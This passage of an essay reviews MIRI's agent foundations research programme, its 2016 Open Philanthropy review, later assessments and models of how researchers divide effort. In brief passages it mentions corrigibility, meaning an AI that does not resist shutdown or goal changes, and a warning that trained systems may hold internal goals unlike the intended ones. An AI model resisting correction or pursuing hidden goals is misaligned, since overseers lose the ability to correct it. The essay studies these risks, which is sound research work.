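Soares replied that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on large collections of hand-written rules. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent probabilities and causes in networks, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Jacob answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first to replace them almost everywhere.

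Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an advanced AI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to be able to explain the method. He wondered whether Jacob instead expected the programmer to say, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

That is close to what a developer would say today. Soares was wrong about this, though his expectation was defensible in 2015. Even at the end of 2016, the evidence was consistent with a 60–90% chance that scaled-up neural networks would not be enough. But the exchange shows that MIRI's approach was less independent of architecture than MIRI claimed. Although its theorems about ideal reasoners hold whatever people build, their usefulness depended partly on builders being able to recognise which parts of a system they applied to.

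A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* raised a related doubt when it came out. The commenter thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had acknowledged that work started early might turn out to be irrelevant, but wrote that making no preparations was more dangerous. That is a good argument for starting early, but it gives less support to the choice of this particular work.

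### Which programme did MIRI say had failed?

MIRI began to hedge before most of its critics could claim to have been right. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and said it would split its time about equally between the two. MIRI named the original agenda "Agent Foundations" that month to distinguish it from the new one, according to an update to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

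In 2017 MIRI started a different set of projects, described in its *2018 Update*, in which engineers would build software to test the researchers' intuitions. Besides the alternative to gradient descent, MIRI wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet implemented on a computer. It kept the technical details private. Agent foundations remained "a major focus", and Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new work to end soon.

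Two years later, MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the new research had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back. Soares had said the research had "largely failed", which MIRI explained to mean that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) put spending for the year at slightly more than $7.4 million, above forecast largely because of the pandemic, so money was not the obvious constraint.

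In the same announcement, MIRI gave two examples of its most interesting published research of the year, both of them formal theory. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* mathematically describes the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right.

The failure of the 2017 projects may be weak evidence about agent foundations. MIRI had described the new projects as closely connected to agent foundations, and told potential recruits that if logical inductors didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. Both programmes rested on the assumption that a small group could clear up basic confusions about intelligence before others built it. But because MIRI kept the details private, outsiders can't tell whether that assumption or the particular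 software ideas failed.

MIRI made a broader judgement in 2024, when it said in its newsletter that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and, by comparison, more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. An online account of MIRI's outlook also goes further than the 2020 statement. It describes Yudkowsky and Soares as feeling that their past alignment research had failed, without limiting this to the 2017 projects. Its writer still thinks that hundreds of people should try hundreds of different approaches, in the hope of finding one that Yudkowsky and Soares would consider promising.

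Yudkowsky has also said that too little time remains for agent foundations to have much effect, which is compatible with thinking it was a good choice in 2014. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. An employee has an obvious reason to be generous, but this one at least judged the team by how it looked at the time, which is the relevant standard here.

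### The dispute today

One of the doubters helped to create the field. Under the name cousin_it, he devised the main result of a 2014 paper about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". A proof of it would make both programs cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that a proof exists. Both players get their $3, and a program that always defects can't exploit them.

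In a 2026 discussion, cousin_it wrote that he doesn't think agent foundations has much connection to aligning the AI that companies are now developing. He called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserves funding. His doubt is more persuasive than it would be from a rival, because he loves the subject and has a stake in its reputation.

Richard Ngo disagrees. He argued in 2026 that science advances by finding new concepts, and that agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently tries to find them. He considers it the only part that is reliably good to promote, because engineering work has unpredictable side effects, such as making AI more capable. He also thinks MIRI's plan failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agency, and failing at that did far less damage than building powerful systems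 without understanding them.

Ngo has worked on agent foundations for about two years, and he admits that readers may see his argument as self-interested. He also points out that he was dismissive of the field during his first five years in AI safety. Rice and Manheim report that in 2020 he raised a standard objection to it, that machine learning research can also clear up confusion.

Ngo's evidence that the concepts worked is mixed. He lists corrigibility among the alignment community's distinctive ideas, and it was one of the problems in the 2014 agenda. A corrigible AI accepts correction and doesn't resist being switched off or having its goals changed. But Soares and Fallenstein said in 2014 that a formal definition remained elusive, so the idea that spread was informal. Ngo also grants that nobody has yet built on the cooperation result in a way that makes its depth obvious. The same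 people produced the theorems and the influential concepts, but it is hard to know whether work on the theorems led to the concepts.

A better example of a useful idea is Soares's warning in MIRI's *2018 Update* that people might reach advanced AI through huge amounts of gradient descent, then find that the system's internal goals were very different from the ones they had trained it for. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. The warning applies directly to today's systems, although MIRI hoped the world would build a different kind.

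Much of the current debate is about whether intelligence has a simple theory. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought it was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, so any theory of it would need absurd simplifications. Paul Christiano had earlier suspected that good reasoning is messy in its details. Ngo replied that motion and life must have looked just as messy before Newton and Darwin, and that people can't easily distinguish a messy subject from one they don't yet understand.

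MIRI's own case in 2015 drew on similar successes, including Alan Turing's theory of computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. These examples show that theory can come decades before its use, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the attempts that led nowhere. Another participant in the 2026 discussion cited the steam engine, where engineering came a century before the science. Someone else replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. Both were partly right, and the history is too mixed to settle whether to bet on theory or engineering for AI.

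David Manheim, who co-wrote the 2022 survey of arguments, defended continued work in 2023 on more practical grounds. He argued that advanced AI may take longer to arrive than many people expect, which would give slow theoretical work time to help. Methods that align AI at roughly human level may also fail for systems far beyond it. And many of the field's mathematicians are less suited to experiments on language models, so the field wouldn't gain much by moving them to that work. Manheim wasn't predicting that agent foundations would make anything safe within a few years. His argument supports keeping some people on it but doesn't establish how many.

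He also described the work as among the least likely in AI safety to make AI more capable. Wei Dai was less confident about that. According to Rice and Manheim, Dai stopped his research on decision theory partly because it might speed up AI or help capabilities more than alignment. A commenter on Manheim's post shared this worry and asked how anyone could tell in advance whether a theory of planning would make planners safer or just better at planning.

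Kosoy, whose work MIRI once funded, judges the research programme separately from the institute. She considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, and thinks many people wrongly gave up on them when MIRI declared defeat. In her view, MIRI made solid contributions but became something of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to existing work in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She wants theorists to work alongside experimenters who test their hypotheses. If she is right, agent foundations was a better choice of topic than MIRI's results suggest, and MIRI could have known in 2014 that it was neglecting relevant fields.

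AI's growing strength in mathematics could make this kind of theory much easier to produce. When a reader asked Manheim in 2023 whether language models might speed it up, he replied that they could, but that he expected them to help capabilities research just as much. Faster proofs are also of limited help because researchers first need to know what to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a major obstacle to studying logical uncertainty was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. The idea of a market that no efficient trader could exploit gave them something definite to prove. An AI could now do more of the proving, but researchers would still have to judge whether the definition captured what they meant by good reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 that it would be risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task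 was.

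## What did reviewers say about formal agent theory in 2016?

In the summer of 2016, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) finished a detailed review of MIRI's theory. The reviewers could have been wrong or biased in other ways, but hindsight about language models can't have influenced them.

### Five results and twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI and found its work unusually hard to assess. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from the agent foundations programme. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth with how a system can reason reliably about its own reasoning.

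Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous. It asked them how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved our understanding of reasoning. It asked only the advisers whether such work would make advanced AI safer.

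The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, and the two then reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the whole agenda, especially how it was supposed to help. At the end, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

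### How much progress had MIRI made?

Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would get a lot more done. The comparison was harsh because MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the five results were only a selection of its output.

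Individual reviewers' verdicts varied widely in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the three papers, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about a forecaster that learns the right answers only after longer and longer delays, as happens when it predicts the results of longer and longer computations. If the answer to question n arrives eⁿ steps late, then after a million questions the forecaster has seen only 13 answers, too few to tell which of its prediction methods to trust. The paper therefore assumes that one of the methods is already as good as possible, and gives an algorithm that eventually matches it.

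One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. A second reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct proof. The second reviewer also found gaps in MIRI's own proof, which MIRI later tried to fill with clarifications, and thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises because computing power is limited.

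*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did much better in review. Suppose a program should install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is sound. By Gödel's theorems, a consistent logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar used an existing proof-checking system to build a tower of levels, in which a program that can go through n rounds of updates checks one that can go through n − 1. Each extra level requires a slightly stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real program that updates itself.

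### How relevant was the work?

The advisers generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

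This was a conditional judgement, though today it is easy to overlook the "if" and read it as a forecast. Open Philanthropy gave no probability for the condition. The nearest figure is in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where its executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2016), put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. That figure covered every route to transformative AI, so the chance for deep learning alone could have been below 10% or well above it. Someone who agreed with the advisers could still have thought formal agent theory worth doing in case AI came by another route or took longer.

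In an individual review, one adviser thought that *Inductive Coherence*, a paper on giving mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical links between them, might matter if advanced AI looked radically different from "the natural extrapolation of deep RL". The adviser's example of better research was a correction for overconfidence in Q-learning, the kind of RL behind DeepMind's Atari program. So at least one critic assumed a future of RL agents when judging relevance, which was sensible in 2016 but only partly right.

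Another adviser expected developers to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question", which describes today's language models well. Despite this accurate forecast, the adviser rated MIRI's paper on self-checking proofs as about as promising as other safety proposals, because most of those also depended on speculative assumptions about how AI would develop.

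The advisers also had an objection that didn't depend on which approach won. "Inductive Coherence" guarantees that a reasoner will get certain things right eventually, but that is little help in judging whether anyone can safely rely on it now. A system can meet the guarantee while being certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing time would correct it. A weaker system that misses some patterns but has the right level of uncertainty might be safer.

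In 2017 Dewey published his own rough estimate that formal agent theory would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping to align the first advanced AI systems if it matured and people did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research, especially on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Much of his remaining hope came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the systems of the day. His colleagues, the advisers and MIRI disagreed with various points, and he expected some of his estimates to be wrong.

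### Why Open Philanthropy gave money anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because it had doubts about the research. Its staff found the amount hard to set and thought one could argue for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant partly because it didn't fully trust its own assessment. If the theory was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to support it. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI brought new people into the field without taking them from places where they would do more good, and that MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard methods was valuable. Other reasons had little to do with the theory. MIRI had been writing about the alignment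 problem in depth since at least 2001, when few others were, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy itself pointed out that it did not give the $500,000 for the research alone.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety whom others in machine learning considered outstanding. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI safety grants by October 2017, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical, but it now had more confidence that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely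 valuable".

The amount also depended on MIRI's plans and other donors. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy had good reason to take the new review seriously, because no outsider had assessed logical induction for the 2016 decision and MIRI thought it was better than its earlier work. But a funder that keeps asking for opinions is likely to find an enthusiast eventually. If each of 20 qualified researchers has a 5% chance of loving a piece of work, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had consulted. Praise for the mathematics also doesn't show that the mathematics will help align real systems.

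Later grants are even weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2.65 million in 2019 and another $7.7 million later. It saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amounts by combining its members' judgements. By then most of MIRI's effort was going into the projects it had begun in 2017.

### What Nate Soares predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI what it expected the reviewers to say. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) published the predictions he had sent, including his probabilities that an outside reviewer would find each of the four written papers good, middling or bad.

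| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The outside reviewer was very favourable |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Opinions were very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both outside reviewers were critical |

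Soares was broadly right about the last two papers and underestimated the first. He also correctly predicted that people would accuse MIRI of ignoring standard simplifications in "Asymptotic Convergence". He would have been quite surprised by serious technical flaws, so the gaps in that paper's proof show that he was partly wrong. He had warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

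MIRI had also said that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without a lot more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a bad review is only weak evidence against progress. For example, if the chance of a bad review were 70% with real progress and 90% without it, a bad review should lower a 50% estimate of progress to about 44%. Dewey's doubts are also hard to explain by lack of time, since he spent 100 hours on the agenda and had many conversations with MIRI. Soares later took some of the blame, saying he had answered Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process.

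### Where Soares and the advisers disagreed

Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in how the simplest way to respect logical links conflicted with the simplest way to learn from patterns, and its attempts to combine the two led to logical induction. When a reviewer complained that the algorithms were hopelessly slow, Soares replied that they were still progress because earlier ideals of reasoning couldn't be computed at all.

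One adviser had objected that real AI would rely on heuristics (rough methods that usually work) and wouldn't prove theorems. Soares also expected real systems to use heuristics, but gave MIRI's usual reply that an approximation of a faulty ideal probably won't work well either.

He also agreed that, by default, people probably wouldn't deeply understand how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He had been more confident in 2015. So the dispute was not mainly about what kind of AI would come first if nobody intervened.

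Soares thought two other disagreements explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'. He believed it would be much harder than the advisers thought to align smarter-than-human AI without understanding the principles behind its reasoning. He also thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first more easily than they expected, and he had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems to deep learning.

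The first belief, that alignment required deep understanding, was defensible, since nobody had aligned a smarter-than-human system by any method and the advisers had no proof that it would be easier. The second, that MIRI could change the field's direction, had much less support. The field had recently shifted to deep learning largely because neural networks beat other methods in contests such as the one AlexNet won, and MIRI wasn't trying to win contests. It had about seven technical staff and a budget of roughly $2 million a year, while OpenAI's funders alone had committed $1 billion, as Karnofsky noted. MIRI needed to be right about both, because if alignment required deep understanding but MIRI couldn't change the field's direction, its theory would describe a kind of AI that nobody built.

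### How much weight can the review bear?

Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on with MIRI. This selection made sense for a decision about expansion, but it made the review a poorer test of the whole programme. The reviewers didn't assess a paper about agents that learn to predict one another. Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, higher than for any of the papers in the table.

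There were also few qualified judges. The most important were the four advisers, who, as MIRI noted when it announced the 2016 grant, had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out a rival approach based on machine learning. Karnofsky described three of them (Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt) as close friends who were relatively early in their careers and not a representative sample of researchers. People usually choose a research approach because they believe in it, so the advisers' agreement counts for less than four independent opinions would.

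Some of the bias favored MIRI, though. Christiano, the fourth adviser, had thought about these questions the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Dewey had worked with MIRI before. The outside reviewers, who had no part in "Concrete Problems", were also unimpressed by two of the papers, so Open Philanthropy's finding on progress has some independent support. Its finding on relevance, which it called "particularly tentative", depends almost entirely on Dewey and the advisers.

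### Was formal agent theory a reasonable bet?

Formal agent theory was a reasonable bet for a small group of mathematicians in 2013. Neural networks were only one of many competing approaches to AI, and hardly anyone else was working on the problems the theory addressed. A theory of good reasoning could have been useful in several of the futures that seemed possible.

By 2016 the case was weaker, because deep learning had kept succeeding. Suppose the theory had a 15% chance of helping if advanced AI required something beyond scaled-up neural networks, and a 2% chance if it didn't. These two figures are only illustrative. A 25% chance that scaled-up neural networks would be enough is in the middle of the range that was defensible at the end of 2016. The overall chance of helping is then

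0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 2% ≈ 12%

which is close to Dewey's estimate. Almost all of it comes from a future that didn't arrive. Someone who looks back knowing that neural networks won sees only the 2%, and may conclude that MIRI was foolish to try.

A chance of about 10% justified some work on the theory, because the stakes were high and the work cost little. Dewey thought MIRI was already about the right size to keep testing the idea, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. His position was sensible on the evidence he had, and it fits the 2016 decision to turn down the larger grant better than the increase a year later. A researcher equally good at theory and machine learning would probably have done better to work on learning from human feedback, but formal agent theory was still a good choice for a logician with little interest in experiments.

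MIRI's weakest decision was to stay so far from machine learning for so long. In 2016 only one staff member, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience with it. MIRI hoped to change how people built AI, so it needed to know what would persuade them to switch methods. It could have hired someone to help with that in 2013.

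## How should researchers spread their bets when the winning approach is unknown?

The right number of researchers for formal agent theory in 2016 could have been zero, seven or seventy, depending partly on what everyone else was doing. Economists and philosophers of science have studied this kind of problem since the 1950s, and most of their models recommend keeping some people on approaches that will probably fail.

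### Why not put everyone on the favourite?

The economist Richard Nelson studied when the US Air Force should pay several teams to develop rival designs for the same system. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for this clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Nelson developed the argument in a 1961 article.

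Suppose each design for a system has an even chance of costing $60 million or $100 million, and each needs a $4 million prototype, which reveals the cost. A buyer who tries one design expects to spend 80 + 4 = $84 million. With two designs, there is a 75% chance that at least one costs $60 million, and the expected total is 70 + 8 = $78 million. A third design lowers the total to $77 million, but a fourth raises it to $78.5 million. The buyer should therefore prototype three designs and build the cheapest.

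This works because the prototypes are informative. According to a summary by RAND, the research institute that published it, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends parallel work if the early stages can reduce uncertainty substantially. Alignment research in 2016 was similar. Employing a few people on each approach cost little, and the field could expand one group once progress in AI showed which approach was winning, provided that researchers could switch to it quickly enough.

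Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide itself. His opening case was phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Almost every chemist in Europe believed in it in the 1770s, but the theory had been abandoned by 1804. Kitcher imagined that the evidence stood at 0.51 for phlogiston and 0.49 for Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures (quoted in *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*). If rational chemists always followed the likelier theory, they would all switch to Lavoisier's when they heard the news, but nobody would have been developing it before noon, even though it turned out to be right.

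In another of Kitcher's examples, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays and all get stuck. A group of chemists who wanted fame would do better, because once a method was crowded, some could see that a less promising method with fewer rivals gave them a better chance of winning the prize.

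In 2003, Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that this rule draws more people to the most promising projects than a rule that also rewards later successes. That suits science, because making the same discovery again adds little.

In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, researchers choose between two methods, use whichever currently looks better, and share their results. A run of unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. One of Zollman's examples was the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Interest in the idea faded after a 1954 study found no bacteria in samples from more than a thousand patients, and revived only in the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that it was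 largely right. In the model, groups settled on the better method more often if members heard from fewer colleagues or began with stubborn opinions, though they took longer. If members were both isolated and stubborn, their disagreement could last too long to be useful.

### Problems with the models

Kitcher and Strevens assumed that scientists know what everyone else is working on and how likely each method is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticised their models, partly for this reason. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* represents research approaches as points on a landscape whose heights nobody knows in advance, and scientists learn about it by exploring. That is closer to alignment research in 2015, when people were still inventing the approaches they had to choose between.

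Zollman's result also holds only for some settings of his model. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that hearing from fewer colleagues helps only when the problem is hard, for example because there are few researchers and the two methods are almost equally good. Early alignment research may well have been a hard problem in this sense, but nobody has fitted the model to it.

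It is also unclear what produces a good division of labor. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* describes scientists as coordinating without a plan, by learning from each other and responding to grants, prizes and prestige. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, replies that a good division also depends on institutions inside and outside science. In a field as small as alignment was in 2015, a few funders could decide whether an approach survived.

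The models also fit alignment badly because the companies building AI would largely determine which approach won. Kitcher's chemists were trying to make their own method succeed, while alignment researchers were mostly preparing for a result that others would produce. Zollman's worst case is therefore less of a danger here. If every alignment researcher had given up on language models in 2016, OpenAI would still have trained GPT-1 and produced the evidence. The danger remains for alignment methods, because nobody else will test them if alignment researchers stop.

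### Twenty people and three approaches

Suppose 20 researchers can prepare for three kinds of AI. Approach A has a 50% chance of coming first, B has 30% and C has 20%. Research on an approach is worth something only if that approach wins. Its value then grows with the square root of the number of people who worked on it, so four people achieve twice as much as one. The expected value of the whole field's work is

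0.5√a + 0.3√b + 0.2√c

where a, b and c are the numbers of people on each approach. At the best split, an extra person must add about the same everywhere, since otherwise it would pay to move someone. An extra person on A adds about 0.5/(2√a), and an extra person on B adds about 0.3/(2√b). Setting these equal gives a/b = 0.5²/0.3². The headcounts should therefore be in proportion to the squares of the chances, which are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. For 20 people that means 13.2, 4.7 and 2.1, or 13, 5 and 2 in whole people.

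| People on A, B and C | Expected value | Shortfall from the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 0, 0 | 2.24 | 19% |
| 7, 7, 6 | 2.61 | 5% |
| 18, 1, 1 | 2.62 | 5% |
| 10, 6, 4 | 2.72 | 1.5% |
| 13, 5, 2 | 2.76 | – |

Most of these splits are nearly as good as the best one. Putting everyone on A is much worse, but moving just two people to B and C recovers most of the loss. Kitcher's fame-seekers also reach a good split. If everyone on the winning approach shares a fixed prize equally, people will move until the split is 10, 6 and 4, where each person's expected share is the same.

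Now suppose that 18 people already work on A, one works on B and one on C, and a twenty-first person joins the field. The newcomer would add 0.06 by working on A, 0.12 on B and 0.08 on C. Even someone who is sure that A is most likely to win should choose B, where they would add about twice as much.

The square root makes the first person on an approach very valuable, which may be unrealistic. If an approach needs at least three people to achieve anything, the best split becomes 12, 5 and 3, and the two lone researchers in the field split 18, 1 and 1 achieve nothing.

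### What changes the answer

Research on one approach may be worth more than research on another, perhaps because that kind of AI would be more dangerous or would benefit more from preparation. Suppose work on C would be worth three times as much as work on A or B if the approach wins. The best split is then 7 on A, 3 on B and 10 on C, which puts half the field on the least likely approach.

Some work, such as learning from human comparisons, is useful whichever approach wins, and this weakens the case for spreading out. Suppose approach A has a 50% chance of winning. For the first researcher in an empty field, a project worth 1 if A wins and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5. A project worth 0.6 whichever of the three approaches wins is therefore the better choice.

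If advanced AI is likely to arrive soon, the field should usually concentrate on whatever already works best, because another approach has little time to catch up. Suppose AI arriving within ten years would come from A with 80% probability, B with 15% and C with 5%. The best split would be 19 people on A, one on B and none on C. A short deadline also rules out projects that need decades. But it leaves less time to retrain people if A fails, which is a reason to keep one person on B.

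Some work can wait. Suppose C can't arrive for 20 years and will be easy to see coming. If there is an 80% chance that later researchers would do the same work in time, doing it now has only a fifth of its value, and the newcomer's 0.08 on C falls to less than 0.02. This doesn't apply to ideas that take decades to mature, because hiring more people later can't make up for a late start. Supporters of formal agent theory could reasonably count it among these ideas, though it was hard to know in 2015 whether it needed decades or just wouldn't work.

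### What the grants of 2015 bought

Nobody seems to have counted alignment researchers by approach from 2012 to 2018. The surviving evidence is mostly grants, budgets and a few people's explanations of where they gave money.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute held the first formal grant competition for AI safety, with about $6 million from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 applicants entered and 37 projects won. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. It thought it would be "premature to have confident expectations" about which research directions would matter, so it wanted experts from different backgrounds to work on different parts of the problem (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015).

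The winners covered a wide range of topics. Three projects were about learning people's preferences from their behaviour. MIRI's Benja Fallenstein got a grant for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others studied how an AI could explain its decisions, recognise an unfamiliar situation or judge its own uncertainty, and some dealt with weapons or the economy. However, many of these problems could arise in any advanced AI, so the list doesn't show how the money was split between different kinds of AI.

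Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented", possibly because some strong applicants from leading institutions had dropped out. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have made applying seem like too much trouble for the money. This gap was a real weakness in 2015, three years after AlexNet. But it came at least partly from the way the competition worked, so it isn't good evidence that alignment researchers had dismissed neural networks.

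Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects about 18 months after they began. It thought four were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. About eight of the 37 would have missed the cut-off without its money, and six of those seemed to be going fairly well. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their work as AI safety but continuing with what they would have done anyway. If so, the funded projects were less varied than their titles suggested.

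The review also shows how much one person could affect the division. Dario Amodei, who sat on the selection panel, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, probably because of him, and four of those won grants. He and Open Philanthropy's other technical advisers also judged MIRI's work in 2016. Even a field that funds many approaches is vulnerable to a mistake shared by its few influential judges.

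### How donors reasoned at the end of 2016

A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave money to MIRI that winter and published the reasons. The donor wasn't convinced that MIRI's agenda, or any other, was what AI safety needed, and thought the field should pursue several. Two or three years earlier, the donor had cared more about building links with mainstream AI research, but that work was now growing fast and was shorter of people than of money. MIRI had recently missed its fundraising target, and its share of the field was shrinking. The donor roughly guessed that these facts made MIRI, relative to the alternatives, five to twenty times more attractive as a place to send money than researchers.

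This is the newcomer's calculation from the example, applied to money instead of people. Open Philanthropy had also supported MIRI partly because other funders were unlikely to. The donor knew several of MIRI's staff, so friendship may have influenced the donation. But the argument doesn't depend on believing that MIRI's theory would probably work.

In the discussion that followed, a member of MIRI's board argued that approaches in such a young field should compete for researchers rather than for funders' approval. Researchers know their own problems better than funders do. Secure funding might make the typical project less productive, but it would also allow more of the unusual successes that produce most of the value. MIRI stood to gain from this policy, which also has a drawback that is clear from Zollman's model. Someone has to be able to end a failed approach, and researchers who love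 the subject may keep working on it after others have stopped.

Another writer reviewed the field's 2016 papers and compared the organisations' budgets to help other donors decide where to give. Together, the review and Open Philanthropy's records give a rough picture of funding outside the AI companies.

| Organisation or programme | Money | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | About $7 million from 2015, over up to three years | 37 projects on many topics |
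| Center for Human-Compatible AI | More than $5 million to start in 2016 | Learning what people want |
| MIRI | $1.75 million in 2016 | Formal agent theory, plus a new machine-learning agenda |
| Future of Humanity Institute | About $1.4 million in 2016 | Strategy, human values, agents that accept interruption |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | About $0.17 million in 2016 | Risk analysis and strategy |

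These sums cover different periods, and some of the money went to risks other than AI, so adding them up would be misleading. They do show that formal agent theory was one of several lines of work and didn't dominate the funding.

The reviewer saw that the main risk to MIRI was that general AI might well arrive in a way that made its plan unworkable, "if the answer is just to add enough layers to your neural net", and so had more confidence that the Future of Humanity Institute's work would prove useful. But the reviewer also thought that almost nobody else would do MIRI's work if MIRI stopped, and that this work was more vital if MIRI was right. The reviewer decided to give to both, with somewhat more going to MIRI, and suspected that MIRI's move towards machine learning was a mistake because mainstream researchers could do that work.

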